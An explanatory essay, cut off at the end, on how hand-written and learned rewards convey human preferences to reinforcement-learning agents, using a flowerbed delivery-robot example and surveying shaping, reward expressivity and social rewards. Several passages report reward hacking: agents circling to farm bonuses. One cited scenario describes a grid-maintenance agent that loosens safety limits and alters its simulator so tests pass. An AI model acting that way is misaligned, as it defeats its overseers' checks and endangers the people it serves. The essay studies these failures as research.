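# Hand-designed and learned intrinsic rewards as ways of telling reinforcement-learning agents what people want

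## What are extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, and whose wishes do they carry?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games, control robot arms and, more recently, answer questions in ways that people prefer. People express their wishes through the reward, because whoever writes it decides which behaviour scores well. Often the reward arrives too rarely for the program to learn from, or leaves out something people care about, so designers add a second reward. They can write it by hand or have an algorithm search for one that improves results.

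### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes a state (such as a robot's position on a map), chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It usually assigns a probability to each action, so an agent in a given state might turn left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game.

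Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, write the value of a policy as its expected return:

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

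Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. E stands for the average over many episodes, since both the actions and the environment may involve chance. The first reward is not discounted.

A policy gradient method changes θ in the direction that raises J. The agent first runs an episode with its present policy. For each action it took, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards from that moment to the end of the episode; call the total G. It then works out which small change in θ would have made that action more probable, and applies the change in proportion to G:

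θ_new = θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, and α sets the size of the step. Over many episodes, actions that tend to precede high returns become more likely relative to the others. The agent receives only numbers, never a description of the task, so a consideration that never changes those numbers doesn't affect what it learns.

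### A robot and a flowerbed

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for every other move, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. It can take a short route of 4 moves, which enters a flowerbed on move 2, or a long route of 6 moves, which avoids the flowerbed. A reward on the fourth move is discounted three times, so the short route returns 0.9³ = 0.729, while the long route returns 0.9⁵ = 0.590. A robot that maximises its return therefore tramples the flowers. People would rather it didn't, but the reward doesn't include that preference, so further training only makes the robot trample them more reliably.

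*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a subjective case, in which the agent that does the maximising also holds the preferences, from an objective case, in which a designer holds the preferences and wants a separate agent to act on them. The delivery robot falls under the objective case, but the person who cares about the flowers may not be the designer. A gardener's wish reaches the robot only if the designer passes it on, and in this example the designer has passed on only the wish for prompt arrival.

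### What "intrinsic" covers

The extrinsic reward defines the task, and people use it to score the agent. An intrinsic reward is used only in training, where it is added to the extrinsic reward or replaces it. In Zheng and colleagues' method, the agent learns from the extrinsic reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward, where λ is a weight, but it is scored on the extrinsic reward alone.

According to *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), the phrase "intrinsically motivated" first appeared in a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harlow, on rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. Computer scientists adopted it for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for, say, reaching a state it has seldom visited or meeting an observation it failed to predict. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) notes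 that researchers tend to speak of intrinsic motivation when a bonus suits almost any environment and of reward shaping when it draws on knowledge of one task. A curiosity bonus carries no information about what people want in a particular task, and it does not reliably produce useful curiosity. Lidayan and colleagues note that a bonus for unpredictable observations can leave an agent stuck in front of a television that flips channels at random, and that a bonus for predictable ones can leave it facing a blank wall.

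Designers also add terms for social or moral reasons, such as a penalty for harming a bystander. These terms are called intrinsic rewards too, although a psychologist would hardly call a fine intrinsic motivation, and they do express someone's wish about how the agent should behave. An algorithm can also learn an intrinsic reward by adjusting its parameters so that training an agent on it raises the extrinsic return. The content of a learned reward therefore comes indirectly from the extrinsic reward. If the designer left the flowers out of the extrinsic reward, they are also missing from the standard the algorithm uses to evaluate intrinsic rewards.

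Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can't be told apart by where they arise or by whether they are inborn or acquired. All of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, and both kinds of reward can depend on conditions inside and outside it. The pull of food depends on hunger, which is internal, and the pull of a puzzle depends on there being a puzzle outside. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with food or comfort, so the reward for exploring seems as inborn as the reward for eating.

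Singh and colleagues give an evolutionary account, in which selection favours whatever rewards lead a learning animal to reproduce. Some rewarded activities are more closely tied to reproduction than others. Eating is fairly close and childhood play is further off, but this is a difference of degree, and they conclude that "no hard and fast features" separate the two kinds of reward computationally. For an engineer, this means that the labels describe how people use a reward. The same penalty of 1 for entering a flowerbed is extrinsic if people score the robot by it and intrinsic if they apply it only during training.

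### Why train on a reward other than the task's own

If people care about the extrinsic return, training on anything else looks perverse. Singh and colleagues made the question precise with what became known as the optimal reward problem. Take an agent with a fixed way of learning, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole lifetime. The optimal reward is then

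r* = the candidate r that maximises E[ fitness(h) ]

where h is the history that results when this particular agent learns from r in an environment drawn from the range. The agent never learns from fitness directly. It learns from r, and r earns its place by the fitness of the behaviour that follows. Since the candidates include the reward that simply pays out fitness as it accrues, the optimal reward can never do worse than that one. An agent with unlimited experience and a perfect grasp of its situation would gain nothing from the exercise, because it could find the best policy from the plain reward. Real agents fall short of that, and the gain comes from compensating for their shortcomings.

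One of the paper's two experiments shows an extreme case of the effect. A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can detect a worm only on its own square, and it plans as if its current observation were the whole state, so it keeps no record of which corridors it has searched. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 sampled environments.

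| Reward the agent learned from | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only (the task reward) | 1.09 |
| None, so that it acted at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found by the search | 408.7 |

The bird got stuck with the task reward, because its model kept predicting food where it had once found food. Even random wandering did far better. The best reward put a weight of only 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions that the bird had not taken recently from its current square. This kept the bird moving systematically through the corridors for its whole life, which made up for the memory it lacked.

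The other experiment concerns limited time. An agent on a larger grid had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. Under the best of about 54,000 rewards that the researchers tried, a hungry agent lost 0.05 on most steps but only 0.01 while a box was half open. It therefore spent the first half practising on boxes and was ready when the food arrived. Both worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose the recency feature in the first because they expected exploration to help. The experiments show that a different reward can serve the task better, by a wide margin in the bird's case, but they give little idea of how often it will. Exhaustive search also doesn't extend to large problems, so Zheng and colleagues looked for a way to learn the reward by gradient.

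The delivery robot's fitness is prompt arrival, so an optimal intrinsic reward would get it onto the short route with the least training and would do nothing to protect the flowers.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding to the reward has a well-known danger. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, retells the case of a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 with extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, which let it collect the progress reward again and again without arriving. The following year Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which additions avoid this. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential; a natural choice is a high number near the goal. Then add to every move from state s to state s′ the amount

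F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that the addition does not change which policies are optimal. It also states that no other kind of term that depends only on the individual move preserves the optimal policies in every environment, though some do in particular ones.

The proof is a matter of cancellation. Over an episode of T moves, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

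The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the start and the end cancels in the same way, leaving only the terms for the starting and final states. In a task that never ends, the final state's term shrinks to zero, provided the potential is bounded. In a task with episodes, the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, a condition that Bahrpeyma credits to later work by Grześ. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same amount, so their order cannot change, and the agent gains nothing extra by riding in circles.

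Now try to protect the flowers this way. Give the flowerbed a potential of −10 and every other square a potential of 0. When the robot steps in on move 2 it receives 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9, which looks like a stiff penalty. When it steps out on move 3 it receives 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = +10. After discounting, the first amount is worth −9 × 0.9 = −8.1 and the second 10 × 0.81 = +8.1. The robot has paid a fine and had it refunded in full. Other potentials fare no better as long as the goal's own potential is zero:

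| Potential | Short route (flowers) | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| −10 on the flowerbed, 0 elsewhere | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| Minus the fewest moves left to the goal | 4.729 | 4.590 |
| −2 on the goal, 0 elsewhere (breaks the terminal condition) | −0.583 | −0.472 |

In the third row the start has a potential of −4, so both routes gain 4 and the gap between them stays at 0.139. The last row puts the long route ahead, but only because arrival has become a loss and the long route postpones it. A robot that never arrives gets 0, which is better than either route.

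A potential can shorten learning. When the extrinsic reward comes only at the goal, a potential that rises along the way gives the agent feedback at every move. For learners that keep a table of estimated returns for each action in each state, Bahrpeyma cites a proof by Wiewiora that shaping has the same effect as starting the table at the potentials instead of at zero. The designer's knowledge serves as a first guess, which experience then overwrites. The gain in speed also depends on the agent's initial estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent on a 25 × 25 grid the ideal potential, which is the true optimal value of each state. The agent learned quickly when its estimates began at 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they began at 1 or −1.

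*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct. This appeals to designers because a mistaken potential can waste training time but cannot change which policy is best. It also means that designers cannot use shaping to add a wish they left out of the original reward. Müller and Kudenko observe that the incentive to finish at the goal has to come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it, and the same is true of an incentive to spare the flowers.

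The theorem concerns optimal policies, so a robot that stopped learning early might still take the long route because a potential had steered it there for a while. This effect is unreliable, and more training would tend to undo it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives up the guarantee by letting terminal potentials differ from zero, which has a stronger effect on learning speed. Singh and colleagues argue that the added reward must alter which policy is optimal to change behaviour lastingly. A plain penalty for entering the flowerbed, with no matching reward for leaving, can do that.

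## When can a human preference be written down as a reward?

The gardener's wish to keep the delivery robot off the flowers is a describable preference because a person can state it as a rule and the training system can detect the things the rule refers to. To turn it into a working reward, someone also has to put a number on its importance relative to prompt delivery, and some reward over states and actions has to make the wanted behaviour optimal. Any of these four conditions can fail while the others hold. People also have preferences that they recognise on sight but can't state, and those call for other methods.

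### Stating the rule and detecting the event

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes several cases in which designers were able to state what they wanted. Sony AI trained an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its reward increased with progress around the track and decreased when it left the track, hit a wall or lost traction. A racing fan could describe all of these criteria, and a game can measure them. Sportsmanship was harder, and Sony's team described its rules as important but under-specified. Even winning can need a definition, because human rule sets for the board game Go give different results in a few rare positions. The program that mastered Go received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move, and its developers adopted the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game.

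The robot can easily detect that it has entered the flowerbed if someone has marked the bed on its map. Without that marking, rewording the rule won't help. The gardener also cares about crushed flowers, and entering the bed is only a stand-in for that. The rule penalizes a robot that rolls carefully between the plants but not one that knocks a crate into the bed from outside.

### Setting the size of the penalty

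Suppose the designer charges the robot a penalty p each time it enters the bed. The short route enters on move 2, so the discount applies once and the route returns

0.729 − 0.9p

The long route still returns 0.590. The robot takes it once 0.9p exceeds 0.729 − 0.590, which happens when p is above 0.154. If the bed blocks the only route, the robot can stay where it is for a return of 0, and it does so once p is above 0.81.

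| Penalty | Return on the short route | If the long route is open (0.590) | If the bed blocks the only route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.639 | Tramples the flowers | Tramples the flowers |
| 0.5 | 0.279 | Goes round | Tramples the flowers |
| 1.0 | −0.171 | Goes round | Refuses the task |

A penalty of 0.5 gives sensible behaviour on both maps if the gardener would accept some trampling to get a delivery. For a bed of rare orchids, 1.0 might be better. The designer can't work out the penalty from the rule "keep off the flowers", because the rule leaves out how much the flowers are worth.

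The designer also has to allow for faults in the detector and changes in the map when setting the penalty. If a sensor catches only 30% of entries, a penalty of 0.5 averages 0.15 per entry, which is below the threshold of 0.154, so the robot goes back to trampling. If the long route takes 8 moves instead of 6, the threshold rises to 0.279.

Everyday preferences rarely come with a numerical value. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier paper on the difficulty of putting "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". In practice, designers guess and adjust. Mathewson reports that when OpenAI trained agents to play the team video game Dota 2, experts on the game chose the reward signals and their weights at the start, and the team changed them a handful of times afterwards. The extra signals mainly sped up training,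 since an agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly.

Language models can now write reward code from a description. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two reference rewards for each. One language model read the code of a reference reward and described it in great detail, and another wrote a new reward from the description. The researchers then ranked 500 simulated runs under both rewards and measured how well the rankings agreed. Even with an unrealistically good description, the new reward often agreed with the reference no better than one written from a bare outline of the task.

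Their own method has two steps. First, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. Then a labeller compares pairs of imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features, and an algorithm finds weights that fit the answers. When a language model made the comparisons using the same detailed description, agreement on one of the insulin rewards was 0.84, against 0.21 for code written directly. The method also did better in nearly all the other tests, but it did worse on one of the traffic rewards when the description was less detailed.

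These results suggest that comparing outcomes is a better way to set weights than describing a trade-off in prose. But no people made the comparisons, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could make sense of imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

### Preferences that no Markov reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on earlier states or actions. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards. Abel and colleagues asked which tasks these rewards can express. They considered three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

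One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. In a garden version, a robot on a fixed circuit passes bed A and then bed B on every lap, and its state is which bed it is at. The gardener wants it to water exactly one of the two beds and doesn't mind which. Let x be the amount that watering A on every lap adds to the robot's return, and let y be the corresponding amount for B.

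| Policy | Return, compared with watering neither | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Water neither | 0 | No |
| Water A only | x | Yes |
| Water B only | y | Yes |
| Water both | x + y | No |

y must be negative for watering only A to get more reward than watering both, but positive for watering only B to get more reward than watering neither. No value of y meets both conditions, and a more complex formula won't help, because x and y already cover everything a Markov reward can contribute here.

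Whether a reward can express the wish to have at least one bed watered depends on how strict the standard is. If x and y, the rewards for watering each bed, are both positive, all three acceptable policies beat watering neither, but watering both also beats watering one. For the reward to reflect a gardener's indifference between the three, x, y and x + y must be equal. They must then all be 0, which makes watering neither just as good. Abel and colleagues therefore distinguish a loose standard, under which the acceptable policies only have to beat the rest, from a strict one, under which they must also tie with one another.

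The problem in the watering example is that the robot's state doesn't record what it has already done. If the state included whether the robot had watered on this lap, the designer could reward the first watering and penalise the second. *Reward machines* are a general way of adding such memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) says they keep just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one. In the paper's mining example, the agent earns 1 for bringing gold to a marketplace and 1.1 for platinum, but nothing if it does the steps in the wrong order. The designer still has to know which parts of the past matter, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

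Even randomly chosen tasks can be impossible to express as a reward. Abel and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise, but it needs a full description of the environment, which designers seldom have. Even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

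As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises a general result by Bowling and colleagues, a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference obeys five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice under risk. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, governs how a one-step delay affects the preference.

Continuity, one of the four standard axioms, rules out priorities so strict that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh the smallest chance of a greater one. Suppose the gardener strictly ranks delivery above flowers and flowers above speed. The robot should then take a detour of any length to spare the flowers, and cross the bed only if there is no other route. No single penalty for trampling produces this behavior on every map. If the penalty is 0.81 or more, the robot gains nothing by crossing a bed that blocks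 the only route. With any smaller penalty, it gets more reward from trampling the flowers than from taking a long enough detour.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that some preferences of this kind need a reward made of two numbers, in which the second counts only when the first is tied. For the flowerbed, a single number works nearly as well in practice, because with a penalty of 0.8 the robot accepts detours of up to 45 moves, which is enough on a modest map.

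### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

A designer can also write a reward that meets all four conditions and still get it badly wrong. Suppose that the designer wants the robot to get out of the flowers quickly, and so pays it a bonus b each time it leaves the bed. After leaving on the far side, the robot is one move from the goal, and arriving is worth 1. Stepping back into the bed and out again takes two moves and earns b on the second. Doing so forever is worth

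0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74b

This is more than 1 when b exceeds 0.211. With a bonus of 0.25, a quarter of the reward for arriving, the loop is worth 1.18 and the robot never delivers anything. The robot faces the same choice after every exit, so if one more loop is worthwhile, endless loops are too. A smaller bonus also does harm, because the robot can collect it only by going through the flowers.

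Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend, and hand-written rewards have long led to it. The bicycle agent of 1998 is an early example. In 2016 Amodei and Clark described a boat-racing agent whose designers wanted fast laps but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The boat drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished a lap.

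Mathewson describes a milder version of the problem in Sony's racing agent. When rewarded only for progress, the agent followed a fast opponent, which was safer than overtaking, until the designers added a reward for passing.

### Means treated as ends

In the boat race and flowerbed examples, the designer rewarded a step toward the goal as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show that even a small error of this kind can cause serious problems.

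The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step, and can either stay or continue to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and its average reward per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97 when M is 100 and ε is 0.01. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal and averages −1 per step.

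The value of a state is the reward that an agent acting well can expect from there on, over and above its long-run average. The instrumental goal has a poor reward but an excellent value, because 100 is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a written reward *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, apart from shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

The table works this out for a β of 0.03, with values measured relative to the common state.

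| State | True reward | Value | Written reward at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

Under the written reward, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1.94 per step. One that keeps cycling through the terminal goal earns about 1.00, because it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. The agent therefore stays at the instrumental goal and gets the worst possible true reward. With these figures, any β above roughly 0.02 has the same effect. By the paper's theorem, the same thing happens for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

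Marklund and colleagues trace the sensitivity to environments that have both highly rewarded states the agent can't visit often and other states that are valuable and easy to revisit but whose own reward is well below average. The flowerbed with an exit bonus is similar, since reaching the goal ends the episode while the robot can leave the bed any number of times.

Rewards learned from human judgements can have the same problem, because people favour a position partly for what they expect to follow from it. One agent trained on such a reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The theorem shows how the problem arises but not how common it is. It covers only the three-state world, and the researchers say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

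Designers often use intrinsic rewards to encourage the means to a goal, and this worked well for Singh and colleagues' simulated worm-eating bird. In their standard textbook, however, Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals, because the agent may find a way to reach them without achieving the real goal.

These positions are compatible. Singh and colleagues tried many candidate rewards and kept the one that scored best on the real task, so they would have discarded a reward that produced useless loops. A designer who writes a bonus and never checks the outcome would miss them. Potential-based shaping protects against loops differently, by offsetting every reward for leaving the bed with a matching penalty for entering it.

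### Rewarding outcomes instead of proxies

One reply is to drop the exit bonus and penalise damaged flowers directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind. It guides people through naming the outcomes they care about, selects reward terms that cover them, and then narrows down the weights by asking which of two options people prefer. The procedure is meant to reduce reward hacking by basing each term on a stated objective instead of an intermediate behaviour.

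This removes the flowerbed loop, because an agent can't gain anything by going in circles, but it doesn't help with outcomes that nobody listed or that the system measures badly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine an agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch either fault after noticing it, but the paper argues that there are too many possible faults to list and exclude in advance.

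The paper backs this up with a theorem about how much information a safe reward must contain:

I ≥ (1/p) × KL(V, v)

Here I is the number of bits of information that the written reward contains about the designer's true preferences, and V is the lowest acceptable performance. The quantity v is slightly above what a very capable agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to those preferences. KL is a standard measure of the gap between two probabilities, and it grows without limit as v approaches 0. The quantity p is the best chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the need for fallbacks, since the reward has to identify a great many safe outcomes if most of them turn out to be unattainable.

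How serious a problem this is depends on the numbers. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues get impossible amounts by supposing that one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes to specify and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, whereas a rule such as "keep off the flowers" is useful because it covers a huge number of outcomes. They extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that grouping helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave other kinds of generalisation to later work.

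They suggest limiting how hard the agent optimises, either by keeping its policy close to a harmless starting policy or by stopping its training early. They prove that, under mild conditions, some intermediate amount of optimisation does better than none, even with a crude reward. However, limiting optimisation also makes the agent less useful.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the assumption that designers make mistakes. In their method, the robot treats the written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted, and it interprets the clue in light of the environment the designer had in mind. The probability that a designer with true preferences w would write down a reward r is proportional to

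exp(c × the true value, under w, of the behaviour that r produces in the designer's environment)

where c stands for how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible set of true preferences.

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot travels to a target. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the written reward favoured dirt over grass and ignored lava. The test map was 5% lava. Since the weight on lava made no difference to behaviour on the designer's map, the robot could infer that the written reward gave it no information about lava. It then planned for the worst case among the likely preferences. Robots using this method entered the lava less often than robots that simply maximised the written reward, even when the designer had built no lava detector. All the methods did worse when the reward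 depended on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and target, which could misclassify lava as the target.

The method gives opposite results in the flowerbed example depending on what the designer saw. Suppose the robot considers true flower penalties of 0 and 0.5 equally likely, and the designer wrote no penalty. If the designer's map had no flowers on it, the omission is uninformative. The robot still expects a penalty of 0.25, which is above the 0.154 threshold, so it takes the long route. If the map did include the bed, the written reward would have sent the robot straight through it, and a designer who minded would probably have written a different reward. If c is 10 and the designer could write a penalty of either 0 or 0.5, the probability that the true penalty is 0.5 falls to 5%. The expected penalty is then only 0.025, which is below the threshold, so a robot that plans with the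 expected penalty drives through the flowers.

Inverse reward design can therefore make up for things the designer never encountered. But if the designer saw a gardener's wish and ignored it, the method treats the omission as evidence that the wish is unimportant. A robot that planned for the worst case might still go round. It would be just as wary of harmless novelties, though, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold. They suggest that the robot ask the designer questions when it is uncertain. Their experiments relied on small maps, rewards that are simple weighted sums and a single model of how designers make mistakes.

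### Keeping the rule readable

A written rule has the advantage that other people can inspect it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) develops a method for designing "explicable" rewards, which are non-zero in only a few important states and preserve the original optimal policies. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues produces a short list of named features with a weight on each, which a person can also check. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) proposes using diagnostics from training to repeatedly revise reward code written by a language model, much as programmers test and debug software.

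People can read a reward and still miss its mistakes. The exit bonus takes one line to write, and a reader could approve it without working out that the loop is worth 4.74b. A list of penalties that leaves out the flowers is also readable, but only someone who already cares about flowers is likely to notice the gap. Readability helps mainly after something has gone wrong. Sony's designers could watch their agent trail behind its opponents and add a reward for passing. A reward stored in the weights of a neural network has no such line to edit.

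All this checking takes people's time. Mathewson thinks hand-coding is useful when a preference is easy to codify, but he doubts it can work for agents in the real world, where each new task would need its own round of writing, watching and correcting.

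## What have hand-written social and moral rewards achieved?

Researchers have written rewards for preferences much harder to define than sparing a flowerbed, including fairness, generosity and respect for moral rules. They usually test these rewards in social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does badly if they all act selfishly. Two common ones take place on a grid and give an agent 1 point for each apple it collects.

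In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river stays fairly clean. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does best if the others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are near them, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent is tempted to eat quickly, although the group does best if everyone holds back. In both games, an agent can penalize another with a beam that takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

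### Inequity aversion

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had used to explain why people in laboratory games give up money for the sake of fairness. Agent i learns from the reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's extrinsic reward, N is the number of players, and each sum runs over the other players. The term e is a running total of a player's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The formula uses this total instead of single-step rewards because two agents rarely collect an apple on the same step. The weight α sets how much an agent loses by being behind the others, and β sets how much it loses by being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt.

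Suppose one agent in a group of five has a recent total of 10 and the other four have 6 each. With the weights that worked best in the experiments, a β of 0.05 and an α of 5, the leader loses 0.2 points per step and each of the others loses 5. An envious agent can end its loss by giving up 1 point to fine the leader, which puts the leader far behind.

Agents with no social reward failed in both Cleanup and Harvest. Groups of five guilty agents solved Cleanup, with two agents consistently cleaning the river and the group collecting many apples. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it grows apples for the others to eat. Envy brought no such improvement in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent could keep the apples growing by fining greedy agents, although the group lost a huge share of its points to those fines.

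The timing of the penalty mattered as well as its content. Delaying the intrinsic reward removed its benefit. Overeating in Harvest does its damage much later, and an agent learns poorly from consequences that late. A fairness penalty arrives while the agent is getting ahead of the others, so the agent gets feedback before the damage appears.

A serious weakness of guilt is that nearly every agent has to feel it. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since a selfish agent can eat while the guilty ones clean. Envy can also lead agents to make others worse off. In a simpler game, two agents sat in separate rooms and one had twice as many apples. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed it, though they gained no apples. The formula penalises a gap between players, and destroying the richer player's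 apples closes that gap just as effectively as growing more for the poorer one.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

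An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means that the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and learns from

U = r − w · |target angle − θ|

where w is a weight. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The table gives the average total reward of a group once training had settled.

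| Target angles in the population | Harvest version | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Agents that aimed for equal shares did little better than selfish ones. The angle depends only on a ratio, so a group in which everyone has 1 apple meets a 45° target as well as a group in which everyone has 100. Only the extrinsic reward encourages the agents to collect more apples. The comparison may also be unfair to the 45° agents, because the researchers chose w by testing only altruistic groups.

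Altruistic populations earned more, but the rewards went to a small proportion of their members, and most other populations shared rewards more equally. Mixing the targets produced by far the best result in Cleanup, though results varied a lot between populations (standard deviation 561).

McKee and colleagues also mixed agents with different levels of concern for others because, when all the agents in a population share the same strong concern, some learn to do the communal work regardless of who else is in the group. These agents can't adapt to new partners. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) addressed the same problem three years later and still described generalisation to unfamiliar partners as under-explored.

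### What human partners thought of the agents

Total reward is a poor guide to whether people would want such an agent around. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) asked people about this after they had played with the agents. Their game, Coins, has two players of different colours. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

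Selfish agents, with a target of 0°, learned to grab every coin. A coin of the agent's own colour adds 1 to the joint score and a coin of the other colour subtracts 1, so the selfish agents' joint score stayed near zero. Agents with a target of 45° learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but did not take the other player's coins. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by overriding half of its chosen moves.

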